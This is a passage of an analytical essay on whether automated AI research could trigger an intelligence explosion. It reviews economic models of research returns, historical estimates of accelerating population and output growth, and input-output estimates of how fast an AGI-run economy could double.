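Thorstad's most important evidence on ideas comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because the industry increased its research effort by about the same factor. Similarly, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

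Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI researchers might cope better than people with the growing amount there is to learn, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for them to make. He argues that even a small decline in productivity would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

He also rejects the Turing example. It covers only one moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns last. It also relies on equating intelligence with skill at design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to invent the computer. And if Turing's design ability was far above average, the example no longer shows a small difference producing a large one. These criticisms seem right. Chalmers made a good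 case that the third premise could be true, but offered almost no evidence for the thesis on which it depends.

Thorstad's own reasons vary in strength. The first depends on how implausible an explosion is to begin with, and AI researchers did not find it absurd. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences gave a median 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. Over half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument more than a 40% chance of being right. Preliminary results from 2022 were similar.

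The arithmetic behind the bottleneck argument is correct, but making a process ten times faster would still be a drastic change. Physical constraints will end any intelligence explosion, but Thorstad's examples mostly concern chips rather than software.

The fifth reason is harder to answer. Progress in chess looks linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic, but Thorstad could reply that this doesn't help anyone predict an explosion. Advocates still need a scale on which intelligence has grown fast and on which more intelligence means proportionately better design. Economists avoid this problem by measuring something other than intelligence.

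### When efficiency outruns diminishing returns

They measure how much research a given stock of chips can do. Let A be the efficiency of AI, so that doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers of the same quality run on the same hardware. Ord starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows as Thorstad expects.

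But once AI does the research, L is no longer fixed. On a stock of computing power C, the workforce is

L = CA

and putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A doubling of A now also doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The net effect is a factor of 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the work. The model already includes diminishing returns, so their existence alone doesn't settle whether progress accelerates. That depends on how strong they are compared with the growth of the workforce.

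Neither λ nor β is easy to measure, but their ratio is. Suppose efficiency grew at a steady rate during a period when the human workforce also grew steadily. The two effects must then have canceled out, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this is

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

The ratio says how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

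For semiconductors, this formula gives a ratio of about 5. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Forethought also estimates a ratio of about 5 for computing power per dollar. The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find thus comes from a field whose returns were well above the threshold. This is limited evidence about AI, since chip research also used more and more expensive equipment, which AI researchers can't supply just by thinking. Forethought expects a lower ratio for cognitive work alone, though probably still above 1.

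Thorstad argues that recalcitrance increased because the effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit gained, not per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. If Bloom's figures replace Bostrom's assumption of constant effort per doubling, the machine's own contribution makes its intelligence, I, grow at a rate proportional to about I^1.8 instead of I², which is still explosive. However, Bloom's figures describe hardware, so they don't answer Thorstad's objection that intelligence doesn't keep pace with hardware.

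### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked whether better software could sustain an explosion without additional chips. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modeled how large and fast such an explosion might be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared their estimates of the ratio with his own and with those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

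| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

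Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Davidson and Houlden also note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency grew only slightly faster, about 2.5-fold. The staffing figure is fairly well known, but the efficiency figure is not. In one of his sources, the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware.

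Another source attributes nearly all the efficiency gains in training from 2012 to 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. Without them, efficiency would have improved only about 2.6-fold in those eleven years. If only gains that don't depend on scale were available on a fixed stock of chips, the ratio would be about 0.1 and a software explosion would be impossible. That may be too pessimistic, since developers could keep finding improvements that work at their existing scale. But the finding is a serious reason not to assume that past efficiency gains would continue without more chips.

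### Two conditions instead of one

All the estimates so far treat research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that the usual equations imply some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equations also imply that enough copies of a mediocre AI could do anything a much better one can.

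Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, L human researchers can support at most

R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

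in total research. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is 0, research is at most ten times what the people could do alone, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times. Bottlenecks are real in both cases, but how much they matter depends on a number that nobody knows well.

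A software explosion then requires each doubling of research input to more than double both efficiency and that maximum. Neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the AI workforce doesn't grow, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He fits a curve to how long people need for METR's test tasks. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He then counts only the 46% of the growth that another study attributes to software rather than to more computing power.

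His central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure depends on 96 test tasks being a fair guide to AI research. Ord's complaint that most of METR's tasks are routine computer work applies here too.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs, with these results:

| Requirement met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
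| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and the data come from different periods, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else together.

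The model defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so a system that becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient. An explosion driven by superhuman judgment could therefore happen in ways the model's two conditions don't capture.

### Scarce computing power and research that can't be split up

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out. A million AI systems doing research with the same chips as before can have far more ideas than human researchers do, but they can't test more of them.

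How much this matters again depends on how well research labor can substitute for experiments. Suppose the research workforce grows a hundredfold while the number of experiments stays the same. If every idea needs its own experiment, progress doesn't speed up at all. If progress follows the standard economic formula that multiplies the square root of ideas by the square root of experiments, it speeds up tenfold, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments. Tadepalli reports estimates ranging from cases like the first to cases where thinking and computing can largely replace each other.

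Eth and Davidson consider this objection along with a related one, that training a new system from scratch takes months. They think there are ways around both. They point out that algorithmic improvements have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could progressively speed these up. If each experiment needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many.

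The reply works well when small experiments are enough to settle the question. It is weaker if the important improvements appear only in very large systems, because researchers would want to use each saving to run a larger experiment. Even where the reply works, it removes a fixed limit on the number of experiments without showing that the number would grow fast enough.

Trammell (2026) also objects, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that the equations assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. He imagines a factory where engineers are trying to speed up robot production. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. AI research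 has a similar constraint, because many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that wait.

Trammell therefore adds a third quantity, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than AI technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

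Past data can't show which of these cases applies, because research has usually lacked researchers and rarely lacked ways to use them. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its full records. Trammell expects this to give research a large one-time boost. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. The result would bear directly on the third premise, but hardly anyone has studied the question.

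### Software, chips and factories

If software research alone can't sustain an explosion, AI might still cause one by improving chips or making more of them. Forethought distinguishes three types of explosion, each adding a feedback loop to the one before. The table gives its rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI does the work, if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't intervene. The last column converts its estimates of the room for improvement into jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming that each jump takes a thousandfold rise in effective compute, as in recent years.

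| Type | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Odds of acceleration | Possible jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new system | 50% | About 4 |
| Chip-technology | Chip research and design as well | Many months, to make enough new chips | 75% | About 6 |
| Full-stack | Mining, building and running chip factories as well | Years, to build factories | 90% | About 8 to 11 |

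The odds increase further down the table because duplicated ideas don't hold back physical production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories if they have the raw materials, and any improvement in the robots pushes the return above 1. But the delays also get longer, so the most likely type of explosion would also take the longest to start.

Davidson and colleagues reach a similar result by linking different areas of research. Progress in one area helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single area could do so alone. The six-year singularity in their simulation requires full automation of software research but only 5% automation in other areas. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition matters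 because people would still do 95% of the research outside software at the start.

The number of possible jumps is more useful for judging Chalmers's third premise than the trillionfold increases in effective compute behind those jumps. Even a software explosion that used all the available room for improvement would yield only about four jumps. This is another form of Thorstad's fifth objection, that huge gains in inputs bring much smaller gains in ability. Four jumps beyond the best human researchers could still be a large advance, since two jumps separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. But nobody has a scale for how many jumps would make a machine as far above us as we are above mice. The conversion from effective compute to jumps may also fail for systems that learn in new ways.

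Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid scenario, a software explosion multiplies effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. In the bumpy scenario, software progress stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and progress speeds up again only once AI can improve and produce hardware. In the gradual scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, and an explosion begins only after robots take over chip production. Progress is then about as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, and it speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In the bumpy and gradual scenarios, AI far above human level arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry.

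## Historical data: whether growth has accelerated before

In models of automated AI research, AI researchers make progress that increases their own number. A similar feedback loop may have driven growth for most of human history, as people made advances that allowed the population to grow. If so, growth was accelerating for thousands of years before computers. The evidence is a few estimates of past population and output, and the oldest are largely guesses.

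### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's group assumed the opposite for people, because people can communicate and so work together against nature. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that they took 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted an equation in which the growth rate rises with population. In the best fit, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population, which is the r = 2 case of the feedback equation. The solution is

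N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bracket reaches zero on 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the group gave a margin of error of five and a half years. They argued that technology had always kept up with the need for food, so our descendants would not starve. Instead they would be "squeezed to death", a phrase that Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* picked up that year.

The formula predicted population well for decades. Willms points out that in 1994, about halfway to the date, population was still above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had already fallen below what the formula requires. The table compares the required rates with those that the economist Kremer (1993) compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

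| Decade | Growth per year on the formula | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and was below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Because of the fast growth in the 1960s, population stayed above the formula's curve until about 2000. For October 2025, the formula gives about 165 billion people, while the United Nations figure in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* is 8.25 billion, growing by 0.8% a year.

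*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. A limit would have stopped the curve eventually, but it doesn't explain the slowdown, which happened because families had fewer children while most of the world was getting richer.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's model explains both why population growth might have accelerated and why it stopped. He assumes that output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

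Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A/p^(1−α), which falls as population rises. Two assumptions complete the loop:

- Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people at the same income, as Thomas Malthus argued.
- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, so A grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person.

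Income stays at subsistence only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The population growth rate is then gp/(1−α), which is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's formula.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Here are some of them.

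| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The growth rate didn't rise in exact proportion to population, but under exponential growth it would have stayed constant. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people later grew faster in both technology and population. This comparison doesn't apply to modern countries, which can use one another's inventions and so can be rich, as Belgium is, without having invented much of what they use.

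Independent evidence supports the Malthusian assumption. Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards. In *WEEK 2*, his notes for a graduate course, the economic historian DeLong (2026) likewise writes that technology increased the population from 5000 BC to 1500 but did not improve people's lives.

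The assumption about ideas is more doubtful, since inventions may get harder to find. Kremer therefore tried a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of the population, p, is then proportional to roughly p^(2/3), so the population in the model still becomes infinite in a finite time.

The feedback loop broke when more output stopped producing more people. In a more realistic version of the model, population takes time to respond to income. As technological progress accelerates, population can't keep up, so income gradually rises above subsistence. Once people are well off, further increases in income lead them to have fewer children.

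Thorstad rightly treats the population forecast as a warning against projecting any accelerating trend. The trend ended long before the planet ran out of room, because people changed their behavior in a way nobody could have predicted from the curve. But that cause may not apply to other feedback loops. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same theory to explain both the ancient acceleration and the halt in the twentieth century. It argues that AI workers could restart the loop because investment reliably produces more of them, whereas prosperity does not reliably produce more people.

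### Hanson's growth modes

Because population stopped tracking what people can produce, later researchers have mostly studied world product, the value of everything the world makes in a year. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of world product with a series of exponentials. On this view, the growth rate stays steady for a very long time and then jumps to a much higher level, rather than rising smoothly.

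| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

The last row looks odd because, in Hanson's model, the world was still moving from farming to industry in the twentieth century, so the economy of his day doubled only about every 15 years. Each new mode grew 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is similar, the economy will double every one to two weeks.

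This estimate, which Hanson called remarkably precise, is precise only because of the model he chose. He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred model, but with it the same reasoning puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the four-exponential model also forecast the twentieth century better. It predicted a 35-fold rise in world product and his preferred model a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold. World product has not reached a six-year doubling time since, and took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

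Hanson's view of what could cause another jump in growth doesn't depend on these numbers. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that only something that affects the whole economy could produce one, and that machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough.

### Roodman's date

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, presents a model of economic growth that allows for accidents such as plagues and wars, which a smooth curve leaves out. Roodman used estimates of world product from 10,000 BC, when he put it at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each), to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push output up or down at every moment. A shock also affects later growth, because a smaller economy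 grows more slowly.

Roodman's fitted model reaches infinite output in nearly every simulated future, although he had hoped that randomness would make this possible but not inevitable. The median year is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. This range allows for imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median year.

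Roodman tested that possibility by fitting the model to the data before a given year and checking its forecast. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than in most paths. So growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower than it predicted.

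Roodman's smooth curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, requires output to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled from 2000 to 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. With that growth rate and the same degree of feedback, the curve would reach infinity in about 2069, 22 years later.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread. When he included natural resources that the economy uses up in his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that if another explosion comes, AI is its most plausible cause.

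### How far to trust the data

Participants in this debate agree that the early figures are poor. Roodman quotes a standard atlas of historical population: "[We] haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Estimates of ancient output add little information, since most are the population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person near subsistence.

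Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) makes the most thorough case against the smooth curve. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, and found that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does.

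The older part of the trend is fragile because it depends on the estimate of world population in AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population growth accelerated from 0.038% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. Kremer puts the population in AD 1 at 170 million, but the historian Angus Maddison's estimate, which *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses, is 231 million. Substituting Maddison's estimate into Kremer's series removes the acceleration, because growth becomes 0.041% a year in both periods.

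Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fitted newer data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every two thousand years. Growth then gradually sped up, but population followed a hyperbola only from around 1700.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in reply to Garfinkel that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thought that discarding them weakens the case for both sides. He argued that a series of separate exponentials should fit better than one accelerating curve because it has more adjustable numbers, but it fits badly after 1500, when the data are good. He also argued that the main reason to believe in separate jumps is the traditional story of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, which is no more rigorous than the figures Garfinkel rejects.

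In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. In Kremer's model, the growth rate is proportional to population, but a growth rate proportional to any positive power of the growing quantity also gives a singularity. For world product, Roodman estimates that power at about 0.55. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought all the episodes might be in the past.

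The data can't settle whether growth before 1500 accelerated. This matters for forecasts because if growth has accelerated smoothly, we should expect further acceleration and need to explain the slowdown since the 1970s, whereas if growth comes in jumps, another jump needs a new cause. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a more modest position, that explosive growth has some probability because growth has risen so much before, whatever the reason. That seems about as much as the ancient data can support.

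### The industrial revolution as a precedent

The evidence for the last few centuries is much better. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took, using DeLong's estimates. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
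| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

Growth in the late nineteenth century was five times as fast as before 1765, a change that took about 13 decades. Between 1960 and 1975, some 21 decades after 1765, it was nearly 14 times the pre-1765 rate. On Roodman's figures, world output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. Population rose less than eightfold, so output per person rose about thirteenfold, after thousands of years in which most people lived barely above subsistence.

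Past accelerations in growth did not require cleverer people. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that even if modern brains are only 40,000 years old, which is a controversial view, very little technical progress followed for tens of thousands of years. Scores on intelligence tests did rise in the twentieth century, along with schooling and nutrition, but industrial growth was well under way by then. People instead changed how they organized research and production, and they gained the use of much more power. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, compares the 100 watts that a laborer's muscles supply with the 10 kilowatts that the average American uses around the clock, which is a hundred times as much.

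Crawford also points out that after two centuries machines still can't do every physical task that people do, or even every task that horses do. They transformed society anyway because they did many tasks cheaply. That transformation is the largest economic change on record, and it is the best historical evidence that a transition can be a singularity in the broad sense without any superhuman mind. Vinge's definition would exclude it because he requires superhuman intelligence.

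The precedent is a much weaker guide to speed. Inventors built the first steam engines in the early 1700s, yet horses still did most of the plowing two centuries later. Crawford expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, since people have to adapt it to each new use. A transition of that length would fit the definition of transformative AGI, but not Hassabis's forecast of a decade.

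It is also only one case, and people remember it because it was exceptional. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all changed daily life, but Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. That record suggests that major new technologies usually sustain growth rather than speed it up. Growth would also be starting from a higher rate this time. A tenfold rise from 0.35% gives only 3.5%, but a tenfold rise from 3% gives 30%. At that rate the economy doubles in under three years, and factories and power plants would have to be built at that pace too.

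AI could also differ from industrial machines in the kind of work it replaces, which could make its effects either larger or smaller. Industrial machines mostly replaced muscle, and people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. That work became more valuable because each worker now directed far more power. If AI could also do the mental work, people would have much less to move into, and companies could manufacture labor. No earlier technology made that possible, so we can't tell from history alone how much faster such an economy would grow.

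## Production data and growth models: what human-level AI could do with existing technology

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers, which no economy has ever been able to do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, based the estimate on US government records of what every industry buys from every other. He assumed AGI but no other new technology, and no AI that improves itself into superintelligence. He found that physical output could double about once a year, whereas it now takes decades.

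This calculation assumes only human-level AI and existing technology. If it is even roughly right, human-level AI alone could bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and much faster.

### Why AGI would bring robot workers

Binder expects AI that can do all remote work to be able to do physical work too. Remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, which require real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to keep learning. He argues that a system with those skills could also operate a machine.

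Machines that a human-level AI could operate already exist. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Human-operated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they have also built structures under water and performed surgery. Even crude hands are enough for many manual tasks, since amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

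The weakest step in the argument is from doing remote work to controlling robots. Human operators have handled objects since infancy, whereas an AI that designs gearboxes well might still need years of practice before it could assemble one. Today's robots can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes, but fitting out a factory is much harder. Defining AGI to include physical work avoids the problem, but then AGI may arrive later.

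Robot labor would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. Binder thinks $30,000 is realistic if robots are made in the same volumes as cars, because a humanoid robot has much the same parts as a car.

The cost of running the AI that controls a robot is less certain. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses an estimate that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. At the central estimate, one server with eight AI chips would replace over a hundred workers. In replies to readers, Binder conceded that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

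### How fast an economy can copy itself

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. An input-output table lists what each industry uses to make its product, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into aluminum. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by no more than a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

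John von Neumann, whose remark about progress gave the singularity its name, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. Take an economy with a single industry. Half its output replaces what production uses up, meaning materials, energy and worn-out equipment. Each unit of yearly output needs 0.7 units of capital. If the economy reinvests the other half of its output, then

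maximum growth = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71, or 71% a year

New capital starts producing at once in this example, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles in slightly less than a year.

Rich countries lack the workers to staff extra factories, so they don't grow like this. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of their investment replaces old equipment. If they could manufacture workers, investing far more would be profitable.

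With many industries, the surplus also has to consist of the right goods, since nobody can use spare steel as a lathe. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, the output has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is the materials and services that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is new capital. The matrices A, D and B come from the government tables. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

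Binder's series solves it for the 398 industries that the tables cover in enough detail, plus two new ones that supply robots and computing. The rows below add one complication at a time and show doubling times in months.

| Included in the calculation | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
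| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half the surplus | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Even the slowest case, 36 months, means growth of 26% a year, which is close to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Delays slow growth because an earlier, smaller economy produced the capital that enters service today. In the one-industry example, if new capital takes a year to start working, maximum growth falls from 71% to 45% a year. With a two-year delay, output still doubles in about two years.

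The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Robots and data centers together make up only 2%. Binder writes that a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly, but in his own series the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours. That is a large effect, though growth would still be far faster than any on record.

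The tables are good evidence about what production needs at its present scale. Leontief's steel forecast concerned an economy five years away with much the same industries, whereas Binder's machinery industry has sixteen times its present share of output. Averages can also hide bottlenecks. One reader objected that output of the most advanced chips might be hard to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broader industry might contain a hidden bottleneck.

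Other simplifications make the estimate of growth too low. Companies today use a lot of machinery per worker because workers are expensive. If labor were nearly free, a steel mill run as it would have been in 1947, with many more workers and less equipment, might be the better investment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for such choices, along with savings on offices and other things that only people need. Its central range for the doubling time is four to eight months. This estimate is much more speculative, partly because it extrapolates from small past changes in wages to a collapse in the cost of labor.

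### Starting from today's economy

No country could begin at the maximum rate, because much of what its factories make can't serve as new capital. In the one-industry example, if only a tenth of output can serve as new capital, capacity grows at 0.1/0.7, or 14% a year, however much people are willing to save.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simple model of the transition. Investors put a share f of the old economy's output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at its own maximum rate g. If each unit of yearly output needs v units of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

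T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f) years

The share f has little effect on the doubling time because it is inside the logarithm. The economy doubles in about five years when f is 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years when f is 0.1%.

Binder then modeled the transition for 71 industries, holding people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because current output is so small. Electricity and other utilities, the slowest of the important industries, take 2.4 to 4.3 years to double, depending on working hours. If construction takes half a year and people save half their income, utilities double in 4.3 years even with round-the-clock shifts, then double again in 2.3 years. The number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

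Physical goods would become more expensive in the early years, because investors would compete with everyone else for machines and builders. More people might work in factories while the investment boom lasted.

The model assumes a planner who invests optimally from the first day, with robots that already work. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated factories would break down often. But companies would probably have automated a good deal before AGI was complete, which would shorten the transition. The estimate of about four years is based on what production allows, and nobody knows how close a market would come to it.

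### Labor that grows like capital

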